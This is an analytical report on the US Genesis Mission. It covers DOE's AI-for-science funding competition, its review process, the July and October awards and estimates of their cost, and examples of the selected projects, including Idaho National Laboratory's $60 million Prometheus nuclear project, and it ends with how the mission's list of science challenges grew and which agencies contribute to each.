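The most detailed public description of the review criteria comes from a summary of DOE's March webinar that MIT (2026) posted for its researchers. An AI tool wrote the summary, so its details may not be exact. It lists four criteria: scientific and technical innovation, potential for AI advantage, relevance to the DOE office concerned, and the strength of the team and its plan. Specialists in each science and in AI would review the applications. DOE could use outside reviewers or only its own. Every award also had to pass a research security review.

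DOE could also consider whether computing resources were available, a factor it added in April. It did not guarantee teams the computing time they needed, and, according to the MIT summary, it expected requests for its machines to exceed supply. A good proposal that needed a great deal of computing time could therefore lose to one that needed less.

DOE had 82 days between the Phase I deadline and the summit to process more than 5,000 applications, or about 60 a day, including weekends. It called its review "rigorous", but its announcement includes figures only for the winners. Without scores or success rates for individual topics, it is hard to tell how well the review worked at that speed.

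The figure of more than 5,000 applications comes from Energy Secretary Chris Wright's speech at the summit, according to *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026). DOE selected 278, or about 5.6 percent. A team's odds may have been somewhat better. If DOE counted separate applications from members of the same team, there were fewer teams than applications.

| Type of institution | Projects led | Share of the 278 | Institutions taking part |
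|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 7% | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| **Total** | **278** | | **342** |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 19 projects. The funding rules probably explain much of this. A company could expect only about a fifth of a project's budget and had to pay part of its own costs, so it had little reason to take on the work of leading. Joining another team was much easier, and the team often needed a company to qualify.

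The laboratories are also involved in more projects than they lead. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which includes some projects added in October, shows the laboratory leading seven projects and contributing to another 30. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are involved in the July selections.

Universities lead three-fifths of the projects. DOE required teams from more than one institution and planned to make most awards to the institution leading the team. These facts do not fit well with Dahlkamp's description of the Genesis Mission as part of an effort to steer research money towards individual researchers and away from institutions such as universities.

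### What the awards add up to

DOE announced the size of only one July award, the $60 million for a nuclear energy project called Prometheus. Nuclear News identifies it as a Phase II award led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, a partner in the project, calls it the mission's first Phase II award. If it was the only one in July, the other 277 projects were all Phase I, and their cost is easy to estimate:

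- At $500,000 each, 277 Phase I awards cost about $139 million. Adding the $60 million gives $199 million.
- At $750,000 each, they cost about $208 million. Adding the $60 million gives $268 million.

Under Secretary Darío Gil's figure of "over $250 million" is near the top of this range. To reach it, the Phase I awards would have to average at least $686,000, so most teams must have asked for close to the maximum. Gil must also have counted most of the $60 million, because the largest possible Phase I awards plus only the first year's $20 million would total just $228 million.

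By this estimate, the July awards left at least about $26 million of the $293.76 million unused, unless DOE exceeded the Phase I limit. AIP reported that the $60 million is about one-fifth of all the money announced. It was probably comparing the $60 million with the full $293.76 million available, of which it is 20.4 percent.

The Phase I total is still an estimate, because DOE's list of winners does not establish the exact figure. MeriTalk reports that the department released little information beyond that list. Brookhaven's own list gives each project's title, lead institution and lead scientist, but no award amounts.

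### Why one award could reach $60 million

The $60 million award is four times the top of the usual Phase II range, and the Department of Energy mentioned no exceptions to that range when it opened the competition in March. The government's online grants listing, also titled *The Genesis Mission* (2026), gives a maximum award of $16 million.

The amendment of 10 April permitted Phase II budgets above or below the usual range "when appropriate", so $15 million was not a strict limit. DOE published the change more than five weeks before Phase II applications were due, and other teams could also have asked for larger sums.

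DOE does not appear to have explained why it gave this project so much more than the others. One possible reason is the project's breadth. A Phase II application could cover several focus areas, and DOE may have preferred one large nuclear project to several smaller ones. The size of the award may also reflect how much the administration cares about nuclear energy.

### From selection to a signed agreement

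Selection did not guarantee funding, and the teams still had to negotiate their awards with DOE. Phase I teams had to provide a plan for managing and sharing their data before receiving an award. Partners had to agree on who would own any inventions, and DOE had to approve final budgets and work out how the money would reach each partner.

DOE planned to use a type of contract called an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual rules for federal grants. Under such an agreement, DOE can pay a team for reaching agreed milestones or reimburse its costs as they arise. To save time, DOE prepared a standard version that it hoped teams would sign without changes. Teams could negotiate different terms, but DOE warned that this would delay their awards. DOE was still revising the sample agreements on 20 July, two days before the summit.

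DOE funds national laboratories separately, through their existing contracts. If a university wins $700,000 and plans to give $200,000 of it to a laboratory, DOE sends the $200,000 directly to the laboratory and signs a $500,000 agreement with the university. This arrangement may have let the laboratories that lead 87 of the projects start sooner, at least on their own share of the work.

DOE does not appear to have published a count of the awards signed since July. It was already calling the selections "278 awards" in July, before it had negotiated them, so its use of the word "award" doesn't necessarily mean a signed agreement. Some teams have probably started work by now, but it is unclear how many.

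### The October awards

On 8 October DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more Phase I projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's newer name for AI. The Phase II awards average $13.25 million, well within the usual range, and all 12 came through the Office of Science. Universities, including MIT and Harvard, lead several of them, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion power, leads another.

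These 12 teams had almost certainly applied directly for Phase II in the spring. The July winners could not have moved up yet, because only 11 weeks had passed and DOE reviews Phase I projects only after they have run for at least six months. Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", which fits the rule that direct applicants should already have met Phase I's goals.

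DOE put the mission's first-year total at 297 projects, but the 278 July selections and the 18 new ones add up to 296. DOE did not explain the difference.

The October awards raise a larger question about money. At full value, the two rounds together cost well over $293.76 million. But DOE had described that sum as money from the current and previous fiscal years, and said that funding for later years would depend on Congress. If DOE pays for the three-year projects one year at a time, both rounds fit:

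| Awards | Full value | Cost if Phase II awards are paid yearly, first year only |
|---|---|---|
| 277 Phase I projects, July | $139 million to $208 million | $139 million to $208 million |
| Idaho-led nuclear project, July | $60 million | $20 million |
| 12 Phase II projects, October | $159 million | $53 million |
| 6 Phase I projects, October | $3 million to $4.5 million | $3 million to $4.5 million |
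| **Total** | **About $361 million to $431 million** | **About $215 million to $285 million** |

The yearly figures assume that DOE spreads each Phase II award evenly over three years. This is the simplest way to reconcile the October awards with the original budget, but DOE has not confirmed it. DOE could also have used fiscal year 2027 money for some of the new awards, since that year had begun a week earlier. In either case, adding the full $159 million to the $293.76 million could overstate DOE's budget for the competition, because the two sums may overlap.

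### How a Phase I team moves up

Phase I teams that want a Phase II award must apply by 17 December 2026. DOE also reviews each project after at least six months and makes a go/no-go decision on whether the team is eligible to advance. A team that needs more time to finish its experiments can ask to postpone the review by up to three months.

The timetable is tight. DOE told applicants to budget for a nine-month project starting on 1 July 2026, which would have given them five and a half months to work before the December application deadline. But DOE did not name the winners until 22 July, and negotiations followed. A team that started in mid-September would have only three months to produce results for its application. Teams whose AI models could learn from existing data may have a considerable advantage over those that had to run new experiments first.

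Even a team that passes its review may not get more money. The Department of Energy expects to choose "only a small fraction" of Phase I teams for Phase II, and the other projects will end. Teams in the 12 focus areas that were closed to Phase II in 2026 will still have their reviews, but as of April, DOE had not decided whether to open those areas in 2027.

Phase II awards are so expensive that DOE will almost certainly fund only a small fraction of the Phase I projects. If one in ten of the 283 projects advanced, the 28 or so new awards would cost $168 million to $420 million over three years at the usual rates. Successful teams can merge, which would reduce the number of awards and let DOE keep more of the researchers. DOE also plans a second competition in fiscal year 2027, open to new Phase I and Phase II applicants, so this year's winners may have to compete with newcomers for whatever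 money Congress provides.

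## What the selected projects do

The 278 projects cover most of the physical sciences, along with some biology and a good deal of engineering. The Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) gives each project's title, lead scientist and institution, but does not group the projects by subject. Sorting them by title gives roughly this distribution:

| Field | Projects | Share (rounded) | Example and lead institution |
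|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, chemistry and manufacturing | 31 | 11% | Modelling the hot rolling of steel (Missouri University of Science and Technology) |
| Particle physics, nuclear physics and cosmology | 30 | 11% | Responding faster to exploding stars (Duke) |
| Water and atmosphere | 27 | 10% | Forecasting bands of moist air that bring heavy rain (Stanford) |
| AI, computing and security tools | 27 | 10% | Protecting automated research from tampering (Old Dominion) |
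| Fusion and plasma | 22 | 8% | Predicting how long metal parts will last (Los Alamos) |
| Critical minerals | 21 | 8% | Making magnets without heavy rare earths (Rensselaer) |
| Quantum technology | 21 | 8% | Correcting errors in quantum computers (Unitary Fund) |
| Nuclear fission, fuel and waste | 20 | 7% | Prometheus (Idaho National Laboratory) |
| Biotechnology | 18 | 6% | Designing synthetic genomes (Yale) |
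| Underground energy | 18 | 6% | Choosing sites for geothermal power (Portland State) |
| Microelectronics | 17 | 6% | Building superconducting chips modelled on the brain (Great Sky) |
| Fluid flow | 10 | 4% | Designing rotating blades (GE Vernova) |
| Power grid and data centres | 8 | 3% | Cooling data centres (Johns Hopkins) |
| Particle accelerators | 8 | 3% | Tuning a compact light source (Inversion Semiconductor) |
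| **Total** | **278** | **100%** | |

The counts are approximate because many titles fit more than one group. For example, a University of Kentucky project on how power grids withstand extreme wind could count as grid research, but DOE selected it under fluid flow.

Only one Department of Energy programme, Biological and Environmental Research, appears to have published its own breakdown. In August it listed 58 projects, or 21 percent of the total: 26 on water, 13 on biotechnology, 11 on critical minerals, six on underground energy, and one each on the grid and fluid flow. Almost all the water projects in the table therefore come from this programme.

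Nuclear fission receives the most money. If every project except Prometheus has a Phase I award, the 20 fission projects would receive up to $74 million, more than a quarter of the July total. Prometheus accounts for $60 million of that. The 31 materials projects, the largest group by number, would share at most $23 million.

About 40 titles mention AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Another common term is "foundation model", a large model that scientists train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Very few of the projects concern medicine, which is mostly NIH's part of the mission.

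The same few laboratories appear across these fields. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) reports that its researchers are in 42 of the Phase I projects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory leads nine projects and its scientists are partners in 32 more, for a total of 41 (*Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*).

### How an AI-enabled workflow works

The Department of Energy expects the teams to develop "AI-enabled scientific workflows". A workflow is the series of steps researchers follow to get from a question to a tested answer. In an AI-enabled workflow, AI does some steps that people or slower programs used to do, such as choosing the next experiment or estimating the result of a long simulation.

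One of the biology projects is a good example. Bacteria can pass pieces of DNA to one another, which is how resistance to antibiotics spreads among them. Engineers can also use this process to give microbes new abilities, for instance in treating wastewater. Princeton University (2026) is working with Oak Ridge on a model that predicts the routes such DNA takes through a community of bacteria and which organisms are most likely to pick it up. The work could run like this:

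1. The team gathers the genomes of many bacteria, with records of which ones have exchanged DNA before.
2. It trains a model on these records to find what makes an exchange likely, such as two species being closely related or living side by side.
3. The team gives the model a community it has not seen. The model predicts which of the bacteria will pick up a particular piece of DNA.
4. Researchers grow that community in the laboratory, add the DNA, and later sequence the bacteria to see which ones have it.
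5. They add the results to the training data, including the wrong predictions, and train the model again. They then choose the next community to test, preferably one where the model is unsure.

Without the laboratory test, the team could easily overestimate its model. A model might do well on old records just by learning that close relatives often share DNA, then fail on a community of unrelated species. The test exposes that failure because the team makes its prediction before the experiment.

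Other teams can follow the same steps, but not all of them will have such a good test. Some can check a prediction in an afternoon, while others will have to wait years or rely on a simulation, which may be wrong.

### Fusion and digital twins

Several of the fusion teams are building digital twins, which are models that engineers keep updating with measurements from the real machine. An ordinary simulation might describe how a type of pump behaves when new. A digital twin of one pump in a power station would also use readings from that pump's sensors, so the model changes as the pump wears out.

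In some twins, information also flows from the model back to the machine. General Atomics (2024), a company that works on fusion, proposed a twin that would take in live data from a fusion facility and quickly return predictions to help run it. This is more useful than a model that only follows the machine, but riskier, because an error in the model could cause the machine to be run incorrectly.

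Realta Fusion, one of the three fusion companies that Nuclear News identified as project leaders, is building a digital twin of a neutral beam system. The system heats plasma, the very hot gas in which fusion takes place, by firing fast, uncharged atoms into it. Realta wants its AI to help operators find better settings in near real time. Operators can test the twin fairly directly by trying a suggested setting and comparing the beam's measured performance with the twin's prediction.

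The Phase II awards that the Department of Energy added in October include a larger fusion digital twin, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is making for SPARC, its demonstration fusion machine. In Enlit World's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems partners on SPARC digital twin*, the company describes comparing SPARC's experimental results with simulations and hopes to "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimisation".

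Commonwealth Fusion Systems already uses digital models for narrower engineering problems. In the company's *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion*, an engineer explains that SPARC's magnets move, along with everything attached to them. The engineers simulate this movement to check that the parts still have enough space between them, which can prevent an expensive mistake without any AI. Predicting how the plasma will behave is much harder, and the team can only test those predictions properly when the machine is running.

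More than two dozen of the July titles use the word "twin", some of them loosely. The University of Connecticut is building a twin of the water and underground chemistry along the northeastern coast. Because nobody can put sensors throughout an entire region, it will have to fill much larger gaps between measurements than a twin of a single machine would.

### Minerals, chips, power grids and particles

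The University of Texas at Austin and Sandia National Laboratories are designing proteins that bind to critical minerals. Rare earths, an important group of these minerals, are difficult to separate because they are so chemically similar. A protein that bound to only one of them could separate it from the rest, perhaps with fewer harsh chemicals.

The team plans to measure very large numbers of proteins and use AI to design better ones. It can check each design by making the protein and measuring how tightly it holds the target metal and unwanted metals. A protein that works in a clean solution could still fail in acidic mine waste, so the team will eventually need to test its best designs there.

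Idaho National Laboratory leads a second minerals project, GeoFinder AI, which looks for critical minerals in unconventional sources. The team could test its model by hiding some known deposits from it and checking whether it finds them. Confirming a new deposit would take much longer, because someone has to collect samples or drill.

Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a chip project that connects materials design with circuit design. Engineers often handle these separately, so they may not find out until late that a promising material makes a poor circuit. An AI model could estimate the effect of a new material much sooner.

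The Brookhaven team can compare those estimates with detailed physics simulations, but agreement would show only that the AI reproduces the simulations well. Measuring a real test circuit would be more convincing, though making one can take months.

Siemens Energy leads a project that aims to have AI choose which switches to open and close on a power grid. Operators can use these switches to send electricity around an overloaded line, but a large grid has far too many combinations for anyone to try them all.

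A simulator can test such a system without putting a real city at risk. It can calculate how power would flow after the AI's choice, then remove one line or power station at a time and check whether the rest of the grid still copes. DOE's goal for grid research is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 percent. A simulator can test the speed fairly well, but real savings depend on whether utilities trust the system enough to use it.

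The National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) lists work on Alaska's utilities among its 12 projects. Alaska's grids are not connected to those of other states, so operators there cannot draw power from other states when a prediction is wrong.

In particle physics, the University of Colorado leads a project for CMS, a large detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Bunches of protons cross inside CMS up to 40 million times a second, too often to record every crossing in full. The project will use AI to spot unusual collisions as they happen, including kinds that physicists have not thought to look for.

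A search for something unknown is hard to test. Physicists can insert simulated signals into ordinary data and count how many the AI finds and how often it raises a false alarm, but even a strong result would not guarantee that the AI would recognise a new particle. If it does flag something, physicists will still have to rule out a faulty detector or an unusual version of a known process.

Researchers at Michigan Technological University are studying how rain forms. Small cloud droplets collide and merge into larger ones, but air turbulence makes this difficult to simulate. The researchers are combining AI with a cloud chamber, which produces a small cloud indoors. They can change the conditions in the chamber, predict how the droplets will grow, and compare the prediction with measurements. Real clouds are vastly larger, however, and may not behave the same way.

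### What nine months can show

A nine-month Phase I project is long enough to show that AI helps with a small, well-defined task. DOE's goal for fluid-flow research, for example, is to design energy technologies five to ten times faster. A team could give its AI model and a conventional program the same cooling pipe to improve, and compare how long each takes to reach an equally good design. The team could not show in that time that the pipe would last ten years in a power station.

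Farming and materials research are even slower. Iowa State University leads a project on bioenergy sorghum that does not fall over in the field. Farmers there plant sorghum in late spring and harvest it in autumn, so a project that runs from September to June misses most of a growing season. Its researchers will have to rely heavily on earlier field trials or greenhouse plants. Researchers at Los Alamos are predicting how long fusion metals survive heat and repeated stress. They will also need earlier data, because some of these metals should last for years.

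Forecasters can avoid some of the wait by testing their models on the past. Stanford's rain team could train a model on records up to 2015, use it to forecast the next ten years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is fair only if the model had no access to the later data and the team did not keep adjusting it until it fit those ten years.

Phase I teams have a strong incentive to report impressive gains, because they are competing for much larger awards. A team could make its results look better by comparing its AI with an outdated method. The comparison would be much more persuasive if the team chose a good conventional method and recorded its performance before using the AI.

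Most of this evidence is still to come. A team that started in mid-September 2026 would not finish its nine months until mid-June 2027.

### Prometheus

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which leads the $60 million Prometheus project, wants to use AI to halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor and the cost of operating one. The project's three years of funding depend on Congress providing the money (INL, *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy*, 2026).

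The project began before its award, as a small "seed" team. In February, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, promising commercial reactors in "years, not decades". Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that the targets were to at least double the speed and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, the project's website, describes software that covers most of a reactor's life:

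- **Design and licensing:** AI generates and checks reactor designs and prepares licensing documents for DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.
- **Manufacturing and construction:** AI helps plan production, choose the order of construction work and inspect what has been built.
- **Operation:** AI monitors the reactor, looks for anything unusual and recommends what to do. People keep oversight.

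Two other teams support this work. One is building the shared software platform, and the other is turning decades of DOE nuclear records into a searchable collection.

INL wants to keep the information from all these stages connected. If an engineer widens a cooling pipe, for example, the change may affect a safety calculation, several pages of a licence application and the order in which workers install nearby equipment. Today a company might need several people to find every document that needs updating. The platform could list those documents and draft the changes for engineers to check. This seems a sensible use for AI, since much of the work is tedious and people can review the output before anyone relies on it.

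#### Partners and private money

In July, INL counted 32 partners. The website now lists 33: four national laboratories, four universities and 25 companies. The companies include reactor developers such as TerraPower, Oklo and X-energy, the construction firm Kiewit, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA. The technology companies have their own reason to take part: AI data centres need a lot of electricity. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* reports that INL and NVIDIA hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which AI speeds up nuclear power, which then supplies AI with electricity.

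INL's July announcement described more than $200 million in industry cost share "and $30 million in industry capital", and World Nuclear News repeated both figures. According to the website, the $200 million already includes the $30 million, which is direct cash for research at laboratories and universities. Most of the remaining $170 million or so appears to be in-kind support such as computers, software and data.

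The project therefore has roughly $90 million in cash if DOE pays its full $60 million. The in-kind support may still be very valuable, because a reactor company's private design data could be hard to get any other way. But companies' valuations of their own data and software are much harder to check than a cash payment.

Companies that contribute at least $10 million in cash and in-kind support get a seat on the board of the consortium that sets the platform's priorities. Other members can suggest uses and assess the platform every quarter. Their involvement should help INL build something that companies want, though the board could favor features that suit its own members' reactors over those that smaller developers need.

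#### What would count as success

INL has not published a starting figure for either of its main targets, so it is unclear what "half" would mean in years or dollars. The project probably could not demonstrate the full result by 2029, because a developer would need to design, license and build a reactor with the platform, then run it long enough to measure its operating costs.

Smaller tests are possible much sooner. Suppose the platform cuts the time engineers take to write a chapter of a licence application from ten weeks to four. That is a real improvement if expert reviewers find no more errors than before. But the reactor would open six weeks earlier only if everyone had been waiting for that chapter. If the NRC's review or a late shipment of steel was causing the delay, the opening date would stay the same.

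INL's plan for measuring smaller gains is fairly good. The project will record how long the work takes, or how well people do it, before introducing AI. At each major milestone, it will publish its tests, the original measurements and its methods so others can repeat the comparison. Independent tests would be especially useful here because the companies helping to direct the project may also profit from it.

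Another sign of success would be companies paying to use the platform after the project ends. INL plans to offer it through DOE's science cloud and the Amazon and Microsoft marketplaces. Companies can also run it on their own computers and keep their reactor designs private.

The team has built a prototype, which INL says it validated with the earlier seed funding. The website gives no figures for the time or money saved. INL aims to have the full platform running by March 2027.

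## The research areas and which agencies work on them

The Genesis Mission organises its research around the National Science and Technology Challenges, an official list of goals that grew from 26 entries in February 2026 to 33 in July. People confuse this list with two shorter ones, the 21 topics in DOE's competition and the 18 challenges that the White House described when it announced the $5 billion.

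| List | Date | Entries | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's original challenges | 12 February 2026 | 26 | 18 in science and energy, 8 in nuclear security |
| Topics in DOE's competition | 17 March 2026 | 21 | 17 of the original 26, plus 4 needs shared across the mission |
| Challenges in the White House release | 22 July 2026 | 18 | 17 of the current 33, plus 1 that DOE does not list |
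| Current challenges | Since 22 July 2026 | 33 | 17 kept, 5 renamed, 1 formed from 4 older ones, 10 new |

### From 26 challenges to 33

The Department of Energy (DOE) published the original list in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). All 26 challenges were DOE's own, and eight belonged to the NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency.

The March competition covered only 17 of the 26 challenges, although UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from a network of universities and companies, describes it as offering $293 million to solve all 26. The Department of Energy told applicants that the NNSA would handle the eight security challenges separately. The competition also left out the challenge on constructing and operating buildings, apparently without explanation.

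None of the 278 winners applied under the challenges the mission added in July, because applications had already closed. The Department of Energy plans to update the competition's topics in fiscal year 2027, which could add some of the new challenges.

The Department of Energy's list of challenges has grown from 26 to 33 since February. Ten titles on the current list are not in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the full text of the February list. Four of the ten concern health: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and veterans' health. The others cover the prediction of living systems, NASA's data archive, space operations, biological threats, the design of weapon components, and software that nobody fully understands.

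One challenge combines four earlier NNSA challenges, which covered digitising old nuclear records, running more experiments, connecting weapons design with production, and speeding up safety paperwork.

Some of the five renamed challenges also changed in substance. The one on buildings now includes roads, bridges and ports. The one on nuclear proliferation, which was mainly about keeping nuclear materials away from "rogue and dangerous actors", now focuses on detecting weapons development by adversaries.

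FedScoop reported that some of the additions were subsets of existing challenges. For example, the February challenge on biotechnology covered both how genes shape an organism and how to manufacture biological products at scale. The new challenge on predicting living systems covers the question about genes, while the renamed biotechnology challenge focuses on manufacturing.

The White House release describes 18 challenges but introduces them with the word "include", so it doesn't present them as a full list. Nuclear energy and fusion are missing, even though a nuclear project won DOE's largest award. Nine of the 18 are older challenges, five of them under their original names, although the release calls the challenges new.

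One entry in the release, "Stewarding America's Natural Resources", is not on DOE's list. It probably groups together work by the Department of the Interior. The entry covers minerals, water, underground energy and biological systems, and the department says it supports four challenges on DOE's list that cover the same subjects.

### What each agency brings

The table below follows the White House's grouping of research areas and lists the agencies the White House named. Most of the detail about the agencies' contributions comes from the Department of Energy's longer descriptions.

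| Challenge | Agencies and what they bring |
|---|---|
| **Helping Americans live longer, healthier lives** | |
| Causes of chronic disease | HHS: long-term health studies. EPA: chemical monitoring. NSF: basic biology research. DOE: computing |
| Childhood cancer | HHS: patient data, cancer centres, clinical expertise. DOE: supercomputers |
| Drug discovery | HHS: biomedical knowledge, clinical trial networks. DOE: supercomputers. War: rapid testing of many compounds |
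| Veterans' health | Veterans Affairs: health records and genomes. DOE: supercomputers |
| **Delivering reliable infrastructure and energy affordability** | |
| Infrastructure | Transportation: engineering, testing and maintenance expertise. DOE: building design, materials science |
| Power grid | DOE: energy expertise, computers, test sites |
| Natural resources | Interior: data on minerals, water, underground energy and biological systems |
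| **Building American industrial strength** | |
| Microelectronics | DOE: chip fabrication and test data |
| Industrial biology | DOE: bioreactors, chemical processes. HHS: biochemistry, synthetic biology. NSF: basic research. War: expansion of production. Interior: mineral data. Agriculture: crops and fermentation |
| Weapon components | War: past data, checks on models. NNSA: simulations, computing |
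| **Extending the frontiers of American discovery** | |
| Space data | NASA: 150 petabytes of data, mission expertise. DOE: computing, AI models |
| Autonomous laboratories | DOE: laboratories and large instruments. HHS, NSF and NIST: help in building the laboratories |
| Quantum systems | DOE: five research centres. War: turning sensors into practical tools |
| Living systems | HHS: DNA and protein databases. DOE: microbe and plant genomes, computing. NSF: AI and biology research, ecological observatories. War: computing, microbe data. Agriculture: plant, animal and microbe data |
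| Materials design | DOE: X-ray and neutron facilities, materials data |
| **Protecting the nation from emerging threats** | |
| Biological threats | CDC: disease surveillance. Homeland Security and War: detection and response. DOE: analysis of threats, secure computing. NIST: methods for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agriculture: protection of food and farming |
| Materials for nuclear weapons | NNSA: past data, test facilities, supercomputers |
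| Tracing nuclear material | NNSA: weapons-design history, laboratories, specialists |

DOE, including the NNSA, takes part in 17 of the 18 research areas. HHS has a role in seven and the Department of War in six. Most of the other agencies take part in only one to three. They usually bring data and knowledge of the problem, while DOE supplies the computing.

The current list is less of a joint effort than this selection suggests. Twenty of its 33 entries describe only DOE's resources, apart from a partnership with the nuclear safety regulator. Interior says it will supply river and drought data for the challenge on predicting water supplies. But DOE doesn't mention Interior in its description of that challenge, and calls itself the only agency with the necessary AI expertise, computing and models.

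### Chronic disease

The chronic disease challenge addresses a question that no single agency has the data to answer. More than 40 percent of the country's 73 million children have at least one chronic condition, according to the Department of Energy's list. Tens of thousands of chemicals are in commercial use with little data on their safety for people.

Suppose researchers suspect that a solvent in drinking water damages children's kidneys. The EPA has data on where the solvent has appeared and at what levels, but not on which children became ill. HHS has studies that follow people for many years, with genetic data and medical records, but these may not record what was in their water. Researchers could use DOE's computers to match the children's addresses at each age with the EPA's measurements. They could then see whether exposed children developed more kidney disease, and whether exposure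 in infancy mattered more than exposure at age ten.

A match would not prove that the solvent was the cause, because families near a contaminated well may also be poorer or live closer to a factory. So the researchers plan to use causal inference, a set of statistical methods meant to compare people who differ in their exposure but in little else. Automated laboratories would also test how the chemicals affect biological samples. If the solvent harmed kidney cells at the levels measured in children's blood, the evidence that it was the cause would be much stronger.

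Chemical mixtures are harder to study because a thousand chemicals can form 499,500 pairs, far too many to test thoroughly. Simulations would estimate the effects of untested combinations, and researchers would need to check a sample of those estimates in the laboratory. Computing also cannot supply information that nobody collected, such as what a child drank at an earlier address.

### NASA's space data

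NASA's challenge starts with an archive of more than 150 petabytes that scientists have only partly examined. According to the Department of Energy's list, they have found planets in data they thought they had fully analysed. The main priorities for the archive are space weather, Earth observation, and astrophysics.

Space weather is a good example of why combining data from different missions could help. The Sun sometimes throws out clouds of charged gas that can disrupt satellites and power grids a few days later. One spacecraft may have photographed an eruption, another measured the gas as it passed, and a third recorded the disturbance in Earth's magnetic field. An AI model trained on many such sequences could learn to predict the disturbance from the first photographs of an eruption.

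DOE would contribute supercomputers, AI models and methods from its own challenges. Its fusion researchers already model hot, charged gas, so some of their methods may carry over to space weather.

Copying the entire 150-petabyte archive to a DOE laboratory over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 139 days at full speed without stopping. Researchers would probably move selected parts instead, or run smaller models where the data already is. They also have to reconcile measurements from instruments built decades apart. Because the most damaging solar storms are rare, even a long archive contains few examples of them.

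The White House release left out a separate challenge, in which NASA plans to use DOE's computers to design spacecraft faster. The challenge also covers communications and systems for a Moon base.

### Weapon components

The Department of War and the NNSA want to cut the time it takes to design conventional and nuclear weapon components from years to months. They single out large castings (metal poured into a mould) and forgings (metal pressed or hammered into shape) as a bottleneck.

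In a large cast housing for a conventional weapon, thick sections cool more slowly than thin ones, which can leave cavities or cracks inside. Engineers can simulate the cooling, but first they have to turn the requirements into a digital model and divide the shape into a mesh of small cells for the computer's calculations. They may have to repeat some of this work each time the design changes.

The agencies plan to have AI agents do much of this preparation. An agent could set up simulations of several hundred versions of the housing, pick out the most promising results, and suggest the few versions that engineers would learn the most from casting and testing. The NNSA would provide the simulation tools and computing power, and the Department of War would provide data from past work to check the results against. Engineers would monitor the process and could change its direction.

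This could save a good deal of tedious work, but if a manufacturer has a two-year queue for large castings, finishing the design six months sooner may only mean joining the queue earlier. The approach also depends on past data resembling the new design. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so the NNSA cannot check a new nuclear design with a full test. Much of the evidence will also be secret, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the AI has helped.

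The White House lists this challenge under industrial strength, while DOE lists it under protection from threats. The groups therefore do not reliably show how much of the mission is military.

### No breakdown by research area

No source published so far appears to divide the $5 billion by research area. The agencies' figures give only a limited idea of the emphasis.

NIH's $1.2 billion is about 24 percent of the total, and all of it matches biomedical challenges. The six challenges that NIH supports fall into four of the White House's groups. Three are about health, and the others are about industrial biology, living systems and biological threats, so the whole sum should not be assigned to the health group.

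The Department of War's $1.5 billion is even harder to assign to research areas. The department has a role in weapon components, drug discovery, industrial biology, quantum systems, living systems and biological threats. It has published a budget for only one project, a computing system for biology called DB-FORGE, so calling the $1.5 billion weapons spending would be a guess. NSF's money mostly pays for laboratories and data systems that serve many fields.

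It is unclear from the published sums which research area receives the most money. The known funding for energy is small compared with the amounts above. DOE's competition had $293.76 million available, and part of that goes to physics and biology. But agencies have not accounted for about $1.4 billion of the total, and if most of that were DOE energy research, energy could receive more than NIH's entire contribution.

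### How many challenges the mission should have

Shortly before the July summit, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued for a shorter list. The administration had compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, and IFP pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. IFP wanted DOE to choose a handful of priorities and set numerical targets for each.

IFP notes that some organisations put the cost of building AI into a new research area at hundreds of millions of dollars. DOE's competition had $293.76 million for 21 topics, or about $14 million each. The comparison is a little unfair, because the winners can also use laboratories and data that DOE has already paid for, but it suggests that the competition alone cannot transform 21 fields.

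IFP also thinks DOE is trying to do two different jobs. One is solving individual challenges, which means concentrating on the laboratories with the most expertise in each, such as Savannah River for nuclear cleanup. The other is building a shared platform for all of science, which means connecting data, computers and automated laboratories across the department. IFP wants DOE to decide which comes first. If DOE puts the challenges first, IFP would favour work that government is unusually well placed to do, such as basic science, classified research and coordinating the power grid.

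IFP expects a shorter list to cause political trouble because some national laboratories would gain more than others, and members of Congress might oppose a mission that did little for their states. It proposes continuing existing grants and letting every laboratory compete to work on the chosen priorities. It supports more money for the mission once DOE has set clear goals, and worries that a broad effort with few results would weaken support for AI research at DOE.

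The administration added challenges instead. This was consistent with the executive order, which had asked DOE for at least 20 and expected other agencies to propose more.

DOE's best argument for breadth is that work in many fields tests the shared platform. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes its priorities as "stress tests" for that system. A platform built only for fusion might work badly for biology, and its designers might not find out until it was expensive to change. Methods can also move between fields. An AI model that learns to infer the structure of underground rock from indirect measurements might help in other sciences that can't observe their subject directly.

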